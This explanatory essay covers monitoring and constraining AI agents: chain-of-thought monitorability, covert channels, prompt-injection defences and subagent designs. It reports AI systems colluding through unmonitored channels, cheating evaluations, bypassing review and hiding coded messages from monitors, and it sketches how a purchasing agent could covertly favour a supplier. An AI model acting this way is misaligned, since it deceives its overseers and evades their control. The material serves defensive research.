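DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in rounds, rather than writing from left to right. It usually takes 12 to 16 rounds and can take up to 48. After each round, it passes on the current draft, which is readable, and a list of numbers for each position, which is not readable on its face. Each list blends the tokens the model rates as likely at that position.

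Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, calculated the opaque serial depth under both assumptions. DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it derives from if nobody can read what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if people can.

To find out which figure was closer to the truth, the researchers cut each list to the few tokens with a probability above 3%. This did not lower the model's scores in coding, mathematics and science. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position, even in the first round. Most of the lists' useful content was therefore guesses about the coming text, but the researchers could not rule out that the rest held something else.

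DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on existing monitorability tests, although its chains of thought were shorter. This may be partly because its long answers span many blocks, and each finished block passes to the next as ordinary text.

The model can erase a necessary step before it finishes a block. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it, so the 3 was missing from the answer. A purchasing agent with this architecture might draft a payment to R and change it to S before the block was finished. A log of finished text would not contain the draft, so the firm would have to store every round.

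Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model despite these results, because nothing in its early training gave the lists a clear human meaning and they expect such lists to become harder to interpret as models grow. Engels and colleagues also caution that their findings depend on particular design choices, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make a similar model much more opaque. Tests on the actual model deserve more weight when a firm is choosing among finished models. A developer deciding what to train next doesn't have those tests yet, so the stricter rule is the safer guide.

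### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that such a model sends data through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This saves money, and Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more between tokens. How much more depends on the number of loops, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120.

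The report alarmed many safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, who had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought when he helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He gathered from the report that the looping was limited, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would increase it until the model did nearly all its reasoning in numbers. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies could follow and extend.

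OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the computation depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Some critics relented. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this great news and described the increase in depth as apparently minor. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider how new architectures affect monitorability and to document such decisions.

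OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, left more of them empty or nearly empty, and often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests. Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they did on Sol, while monitors given everything generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment comes from reading chains of thought, which have become less informative.

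OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) reports this more broadly, as a denial that such changes explain the overall decline in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, who has joined OpenAI since the 2025 paper, did make the broader claim in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, attributing the decline to a jump in intelligence. Monitorability also depends on how much a model can do without reasoning in text, and extra loops would be most likely to affect that.

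In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) concedes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning. He does not list architecture as a reason.

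Mowshowitz doubts that growing ability accounts for all of it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning it solved about half of the problems that take people that long. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra, given its general ability. The institute warned that its estimate might be too high, because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

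"Within a factor of two of GPT-4" also allows for a sizeable change in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If they had 70% of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is nearly three times as deep as its predecessors. Even a doubling would normally take years. In November they still considered the cause of the decline unclear, but found the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth. They propose that developers who keep an architecture secret publish its depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design, unlike GPT-4's, is public.

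Pachocki's figure and the system card's tests don't fit the critics' worst fear, that the model reasons almost entirely in numbers. OpenAI's claim that architecture played no real part in the decline remains unproven.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds for an ordinary transformer, but it applies to all the tokens a model writes, including those outside its chain of thought. A model can also reason in its tool calls or its final answer. When OpenAI tests models with reasoning turned off, it accounts for this by including tasks that require the model to answer immediately with a number. A firm that relies on the argument has to let its monitor read everything the agent writes.

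Depth limits what a model can do between tokens, but it doesn't determine how well the model uses those layers. GPT-4 and Astra differ in depth by a factor of two at most. Sol came between them, and if the institute's estimate is even roughly right, ability without written reasoning still rose severalfold in the single generation from Sol to Astra. OpenAI studied this ability again in November 2026. As it grows, fewer tasks require a chain of thought, even in models whose depth stays the same.

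Many deviations don't require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, but favouring a supplier on a single order clearly doesn't. A more elaborate scheme is more likely to show up in the agent's written reasoning. For example, the agent would have to track hundreds of orders and plan ahead to keep S's share just under the audit threshold and give a different excuse each time.

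The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the system card. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary programming work along with secret mathematics problems that each took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that could read everything it wrote always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

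Mowshowitz points out that the conditions suited the monitor, because it was looking specifically for mathematics, which is unusually hard to do without writing anything down. He also argues that a task may require a chain of thought without requiring an incriminating one. A revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it to record train times. Similarly, a purchasing agent's tally of orders by supplier looks the same whether the agent keeps it to be fair or to stay below the audit level. Prices and supplier names are expected in its notes, so they don't stand out the way stray mathematics does in a programming task.

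A paper from October 2026 reports that monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought. A model that needs to reason in text will produce some, but the text can serve as a trace of a deviation only if it differs from what an agent that keeps to its goals would write.

### What a firm can check before it chooses

The firm should prefer a model that works in text throughout, including in its memory and in any messages to other agents, because this can help expose schemes that stretch over many orders. No architecture would expose the favour to S on the carton order.

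The firm also has to make sure its monitor can read the reasoning. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from customers since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says this was mainly because a developer that shows reasoning to the public has a motive to train it to look good. Customers may get summaries instead, but these can be missing. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries did not arrive on long simulated cyberattacks. If the firm runs an open model itself, it can store every token and calculate the depth in seconds, but it has to do all the monitoring on its own.

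A customer may also be able to choose how much the model reasons. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when models wrote longer chains of thought, and most of Astra's disadvantage disappeared at greater lengths. The purchasing firm could pay for more reasoning on large or unusual orders, where an explanation is most useful, and use a cheaper setting for the rest.

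## Narrowing what the agent can say and do

The firm chooses the agent's tools as well as its model. It could give the purchasing agent an email account and a login to the bank's website, or only a payment form with a few fields. The form prevents some harm, because the agent can't do anything the form has no field for. It also helps a monitor, because proper payments made this way look much alike, so an improper one stands out.

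The limit on detectors shows why. Suppose the instructions and the form together leave only one proper way to fill in each payment, $r_0$. A compliant agent always enters $r_0$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 1 - Q(r_0)$$

which is the share of payments on which a deviating agent enters something else. A script that knows $r_0$ catches all of these without a single false alarm. If a thousand different entries would have been proper, a deviating agent can often find one among them that suits its own aim.

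Less variation also makes alarms more reliable. If a fixed form cut the false positive rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, nearly two alarms in three would be real, instead of one in seven.

### Designing a narrow payment tool

A typed tool call has fixed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. The purchasing agent might enter an order number, a quote number and a payment date. Software then looks up the amount in the quote and the bank account in the firm's records. If the agent typed the amount itself, it could overpay or encode a message in the cents.

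The firm also lists the actions the agent may take, and a program outside the model refuses everything else. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every call against lists of permitted actions, resources and classes of data, and against budgets for things like irreversible effects. The gateway also forbids certain combinations, so an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. In one set of tests, omitting a single combination from the forbidden list raised the success rate of data thefts from 0% to 39.9%. When a call doesn't fit the declared task, the gateway can block it or, if the firm wants a record of deviations without stopping work, flag it and let it through.

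A required reason gives the firm a statement it can check. For every cheaper quote the agent rejects, the form could require the quote's number and a reason from a fixed list, such as late delivery or failed specification. On the carton order, the agent would have to explain why it rejected R, which was €500 cheaper and on time. Any reason on the list would be false, and software could check the delivery date at once. If the agent had merely misread R's price as €10,400, it would probably have left the field blank, because it would not have thought R was cheaper. The field therefore helps to separate errors from deviations. (Some designs go further and demand a proof with each call.)

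The firm can also limit how much the agent writes to outsiders, for example by capping the note that goes with each payment at 100 tokens or replacing it with a template. The cap should not apply to the agent's reasoning, since monitors generally do better with longer chains of thought.

### Counting the free choices

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If the form accepts any of 200 suppliers and any of 30 payment days, each payment carries at most

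$$\log_2 200 + \log_2 30 \approx 7.64 + 4.91 = 12.55 \text{ bits}$$

or about 12.6. A free-text note of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries up to 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,660 bits. One such note has as much room as 132 payments.

| What the agent fills in | Options | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any approved supplier | 200 | 7.6 |
| Any payment day | 30 | 4.9 |
| One of three quotes on file | 3 | 1.6 |
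| A reason from a list of eight | 8 | 3.0 |
| The cents in an amount | 100 | 6.6 |
| A note of 100 tokens | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,660 |

These are upper bounds, which an agent reaches only if it uses every option equally often. An agent that spread carton orders evenly over 200 suppliers would soon attract attention. Most sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish, so a note that has to pass for ordinary business English has far less room for a hidden message. Nobody knows exactly how much less, so it makes sense to work with the maximum.

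A compliant agent uses very few of these bits. Once the quotes are in, the instructions determine the supplier, unless two tie, which leaves one bit. If the contract also fixes the payment day, a compliant agent has no choice to make on most orders. The agent can use the rest of the 12.6 bits only by disobeying. The firm can cut the total to 1.6 bits by accepting only quotes on file for that order and letting software set the payment day.

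### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers have measured information flow in bits for decades, mainly to limit leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the customer's bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could read the data from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information at all. Later writers also use the term for data hidden in the bill.

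Lampson pointed out that when a program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The purchasing agent could harm the firm in both ways. If it overpaid S, the payment would be on record, but if it used the cents in an earlier payment to tell S what R had quoted, the record might look normal.

Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. The customer would calculate the bill, and the owner could only accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order. Software that copies the amount from the quote applies the same idea to the agent. Closing every channel is much harder. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system, and blocking the known ones could take substantial resources. A less demanding alternative was to limit how much they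 could carry. A suitably restricted bill might leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

The US Defense Department made this official practice. Its 1985 standard for secure computers included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which classed rates over 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It described rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. At 10,000 payments a year, the supplier and day fields carry at most 0.004 bits per second on average, far below both thresholds. The notes carry up to 0.5 bits per second, which is acceptable in most settings but high enough that the system should be able to audit them.

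*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to apply the standard. Engineers estimate a channel's bandwidth, then eliminate the channel, limit it or audit its use. The guide also shows that a covert channel can carry instructions inward. In one example, malicious code inside an accounts payable program receives signals from an untrusted user and issues cheques "for questionable reasons". S could similarly signal to a biased agent through the wording of its quotes. The firm could leave little room for this by passing on only the price, the delivery date and the specification. The security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, still includes a control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, that calls for estimating the maximum bandwidth of covert channels, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines requires it.

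A low bit count doesn't guarantee low harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, whereas a capable agent could pick out that part and use the whole channel to send it. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan, or to tell S that R has underbid it. A limit on bits therefore limits harm only if the sender does not act strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the channel is too small for even the most damaging fact. The argument is theoretical and isn't evidence that today's agents behave this way, but it means the firm can't treat 12.6 bits as harmless. Favouring S also doesn't require a message to anyone.

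### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 while working on prompt injection at Google DeepMind, narrows an agent by separating its plan from the data it reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. This model never reads untrusted material such as suppliers' quotes.
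2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the document and returns a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the firm's policies.

A hidden line in S's quote could make the quarantined model report a wrong price, but it could not add a payment to the plan.

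With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On industrial asset-management tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and could not add a step it later turned out to need. On a separate set of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL cut the success rate of planted attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and a new version that keeps the labels attached when data pass between agents cut it to 0.0%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have worked on every frontier model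 in a large public competition.

Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its score on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

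Garby and colleagues also found a covert channel in CaMeL. When a policy blocks a plan, CaMeL tries again, and its labels don't cover this retry loop. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already listed side channels among the design's gaps, along with its trust in the first prompt. Garby and colleagues built a replacement with a computer-checked proof that its labels control the flow of information, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. Their agent did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

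All of these systems defend against outsiders. CaMeL treats the privileged model as trusted, so if that model favours S, no label will reveal it. The design may still help expose this, although it wasn't intended to. If the plan compares prices in code, the code chooses the supplier, so the privileged model would have to write something visible to favour S, such as a line that names S or a list of quote requests that omits R. The quarantined model could misreport R's price, but the firm could compare its answer with the quote. The tests covered only outside attacks, so they don't show how often such checks would catch a deviation.

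Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path for a violation. It can forbid payments whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It can also enforce liveness properties, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every open incident ticket. The purchasing firm could require every plan to request a quote from each approved carton supplier before it pays anyone, and a plan that skipped R would fail the check before buying anything. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that loops may run any number of times.

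### Agents that need broad tools

Many agents need to do more than a payment form allows. People give an agent a browser or a shell, which runs typed commands, because they can't list in advance everything it will have to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. A list of permitted actions that includes "click" therefore rules out very little.

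They have the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever the agent might find. At each branch, quarantined models describe the screen and answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the 109 tasks used for that figure, single attempts succeeded only 28% of the time.

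For agents that write code, designers can restrict the programming language. CaMeL's version of Python, for example, excludes arbitrary "while" loops, and its programs can affect the outside world only through listed tools. The agent can still combine steps in new ways, but every such effect goes through a tool call that the firm can check and record.

Online services could also offer agents a narrower interface than a website. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose separate channels for agents' traffic, as well as oversight layers that let people intervene in an agent's actions. If R and S both built typed ordering channels, the firm would not have to give its agent a browser. An oversight layer is useful even if few others adopt it. Until the suppliers offer ordering channels, the firm can let the agent research products in a browser and pay only through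 the form.

### Bad choices among permitted ones

Muruaga's main test comes closer to an agent's own deviation than the tests of CaMeL do. It inserted a harmful tool call after the first legitimate one, as if the model had made it, rather than trying to trick the model, so the result didn't depend on why an agent might misbehave. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the gateway cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100% to zero, and that of manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In separate runs, it lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve blocked calls.

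Eighteen attacks got through, 14 of them because the harmful call was the same type as calls the task required. In another benchmark, 60% of attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the gateway doesn't check the details of each call. Muruaga says the design does not stop an agent from making a poor choice within its permitted scope. Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness in their branching plans. A fake cookie banner could steer the agent down a branch the plan already contained, and such attacks got past the extra checks the researchers tried.

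The payment to S on the carton order is a poor choice of this kind. S is an approved supplier, the order is real and the amount matches the quote. A price rule in software would catch it, but the software would then in effect be choosing the supplier. The agent's preference could still affect the decisions left to it, such as whom to ask for quotes, whether R's cartons meet the specification and which supplier to choose when prices are equal.

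Fixed fields make ties and quote requests easy to log and compare, but judgements about quality are harder to check. The firm can count how often the agent rejects cartons from R and from S. However, a higher rate for R may just mean that R makes worse cartons, so someone has to inspect a few of them.

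## Splitting the work among subagents

Even with the payment form, one agent still asks for quotes, judges the cartons and picks the winner in a single context. The firm could give these jobs to separate subagents. A subagent is an instance of a model that runs in its own context, sees only what its part of the task requires and passes on its result as text. A single agent that favours S can act on that preference from the first request to the final payment without writing it down. If favouring S requires action by several subagents, some sign of the preference has to pass between them in messages that the firm can store and read.

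### Factored cognition and AI services

The proposal is older than today's agents. In 2018 Stuhlmüller presented the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that tasks break down into small, mostly independent parts. Drexler (2019) similarly argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers of very capable AI could provide every useful ability through a collection of task-focused services, without building one general agent. They could then limit what information each component receives and keeps, and test each component on its own. Drexler thought such tests would be easier to interpret, because a component with a narrow task has no wider goal that might give it reason to deceive its testers.

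He also wanted independent systems to check one another's work, and considered diversity among them essential. He regarded collusion between AI systems as fragile and easy to disrupt, but conceded that interactions among services might produce agent-like behaviour and called for more study of this. He made these design arguments before there were agents to test them on.

### What experiments have measured

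Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and had it reason in three ways:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step and then answers.
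- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes simpler subquestions and answers them one after another, with the original question in view.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes subquestions, separate instances answer them without seeing the original question, and the model answers from the collected results.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, an instance receives only "When was the band Paramore formed?", so the original question can't influence its answer.

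In one test, the researchers then inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The written reasoning never mentioned these suggestions, so any drop in accuracy came from an influence that a reader could not see.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
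|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without tampering | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions alone produced most of the improvement on the first test. On the second, only separate contexts helped, and decomposition in one context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. The second test is closer to the firm's problem, since a preference for S is also an influence that the agent may never mention. Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and their protection was incomplete because the model can still ignore the collected answers in the final step.

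Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model on four sets of questions and had no way to observe its true reasoning. Their model also had no hidden aim. In later experiments, a trusted model split programming problems into parts, and GPT-4.1 Nano, playing an adversary trying to plant backdoors, solved each part in isolation. Adding this split to an existing monitoring scheme raised its safety score from 41% to 63% because the monitor performed better. This is direct evidence that decomposition can help detection, though it comes from a small model and short coding problems. In follow-up work, the protection broke down when the untrusted model did the splitting. The broader claim, that a long-running plan will show up in the messages between subagents, still rests mainly on argument.

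Splitting the work can still reduce performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better on questions requiring several linked facts when both designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens. In one of the paper's multi-agent designs, every agent received the original question, the full plan and all earlier results. A firm that copied this design would lose performance without isolating its agents.

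### Three subagents for one purchase

For the carton order, the firm could divide the work like this:

1. A **collector** receives the specification, the delivery date and the list of approved suppliers. It asks for quotes and enters each one in a form with fields for the price, the delivery date and the features of the carton.
2. Software replaces the suppliers' names with random letters and shuffles the forms. A **ranker** then orders the quotes and gives a reason for each one it rejects.
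3. A **payer** receives the number of the winning quote and fills in the payment form.

The ranker sees one quote of €8,700 that arrives too late, one of €9,400 and one of €9,900. To favour S, it has to know which quote is S's, either by recognising S from the details of the quote or because the collector tells it. Marking one quote out of three takes only 1.6 bits, so the form should leave the collector as few free choices as possible. The ranker must also put a more expensive quote first, which contradicts the prices on the forms.

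| Deviation | Subagents it takes | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rank S first because it is S | Usually the collector and the ranker | The ranking contradicts the forms |
| Pay S after the ranker chose R | The payer, but hiding it also takes the ranker | The payment differs from the ranking |
| Keep S's share just under the audit threshold for a year | Several, if each starts every order with an empty context | A running tally in a message or file |
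| Report R's price as €10,400 | The collector | The form differs from R's own quote |
| Never ask R for a quote | The collector | A blank beside R's name, if the firm logs every supplier |
| Write a specification that only S can meet | Whoever writes the specification | A comparison with earlier specifications |

The split does little about the last three deviations. It may even make a missing quote harder to notice, because the ranker and the payer then do their jobs properly and leave logs that support the payment to S. A single agent's chain of thought might have covered both the decision to skip R and the purchase from S. The firm can avoid this problem by having software send every request to every approved supplier, so that the collector only reads the replies.

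Early steps matter in other systems too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. This fits the result with the untrusted splitter and suggests that the firm itself should write the division of labour.

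Forms also prevent misunderstandings between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in ordinary prose, for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the empty field for the departure airport makes the booking agent stop and ask.

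### When every step looks proper

A group of subagents can break the firm's rules even though each one stays within its own permissions. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could change its own files, but had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents started making changes for one another, although nobody had told them to help and they had no shared reward. They bypassed review this way in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another. On tasks in the first benchmark that contained a trap, 43.7% of the completed changes that agents made for one another harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

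A monitor that checked only permissions would have raised no alarm. Choudhury and colleagues describe a stricter rule that lets each agent change only what its current task requires. This makes such favours impossible but also blocks harmless help. In the purchasing system, the rule would stop the collector from relaxing a delivery date at the ranker's request while the manager who approves changes is away.

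The experiment involved helpfulness rather than hidden aims, but it illustrates why blame can be hard to assign. An investigator may fail to find the responsible subagent because the logs are incomplete or because the decisive step is hard to spot in them. Better records help with both problems. But sometimes the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, and there is no decisive step. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that groups of agents could even develop goals that nobody can attribute to any one member.

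Information can also spread without messages. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, were organising an event. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recounts, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A false note about R's late deliveries could spread through a shared file in the same way, and an unbiased ranker that believed the note would then reject R. A monitor would have to combine the file's history with the logs of all three subagents to find where the claim began.

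Short handoffs can also hinder checking. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that review each other's work over ten episodes. They are allowed to accept work only after reading its complete log, but each log is thousands of characters long and they can exchange only a thousand. An agent that follows the rule has to reject everything, and then learns that the work was correct. This feedback pushes agents towards approving work they have not read. The firm's monitor should therefore have the full logs, even if the subagents see only short forms.

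### Copies of one model

Suppose the collector and the ranker each favour S on 1% of orders, and S benefits only when both do so on the same order. If the two biases were independent, this would happen on one order in 10,000. But if they have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is 0.01. With ρ = 0.5, that is about one order in 200, or 50 times as often.

Three copies of one model could easily be correlated, since they share whatever preferences training gave them. Even different models make similar mistakes. A study of more than 350 language models, cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using different models for the three jobs should lower the correlation without removing it. The agents in AI Village came from several companies,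 but they still believed the imaginary list was real.

Copies can also find each other more easily. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a model the same quiz and put only some of the answers in each copy's notes. The copies could all write to a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to guess the exact title of another copy's page to read it. The instructions forbade sharing answers. Across five fairly small open models, copies that lacked an answer found and used a forbidden one 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% of the time in groups of 128. In support of Drexler's case for diversity, groups that mixed two models did this less often than the weighted average of the single-model groups, because the two models tended to choose different titles.

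Models varied widely in how well they obeyed the rule against sharing answers. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers when the rule was in place, while Gemma 3 27B used forbidden answers 73% of the time. *Colosseum* (2026) reports unprompted collusion in tests across nineteen models, in both the agents' actions and their messages to each other. Drexler's view that collusion is easy to disrupt looks too optimistic for agents that can write to a shared space.

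### Channels outside the design

A readable boundary is useful only if the subagents have no other way to communicate. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but before the Hugging Face break-in they "began unexpectedly communicating with one another" through an internal service that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

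The messages were text, so investigators could sort them by topic afterwards, but they were full of private shorthand. For example, "poisoned" meant that an agent had already obtained its answer in a way the scorer might reject. In September 2026, about 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) points out that both groups used channels nobody monitored. The purchasing firm would need to check every place its subagents can write to, including shared folders and caches.

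Monitoring every channel may still not be enough. Experiments have shown that models can exchange coded messages, and *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that many such exchanges escaped monitors that could read the whole conversation. Some researchers therefore compare the agents' internal activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in how the agents' activations relate to each other, or in scores combined across agents, instead of judging each agent alone.

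Molinari and Bettineschi developed a version that needs no labelled examples. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 when the agents had the same role, but only 0.52 when their roles differed and it had just one observation of each agent. Agents in different roles share some concepts for innocent reasons. The firm's collector, ranker and payer have different roles, so this method would probably not help the firm much.

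### Messages in numbers instead of text

All of these designs assume that subagents exchange text, so the receiver gets the sender's message but not its internal numbers. *KVMARK* (2026) contrasts this with LatentMAS, which passes on the sender's entire cache, the numbers its layers have computed for the text so far. The receiver continues as if it had computed them itself. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents pass a series of lists of numbers from the model's last layer. If the sender also reasons without text, the computation continues from one agent to the next without being written out, and opaque serial depth grows with each handoff.

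Developers have practical reasons to have subagents exchange lists of numbers instead of text. Lists of numbers hold far more information than tokens, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that written messages also contain padding and vague references such as "the previous step". *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) adds that passing numbers can improve accuracy and save time, but acknowledges that people cannot read the messages. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that also produces text for inspection, but a monitor that reads this text may miss part of what the receiver gets, because the text is a separate output.

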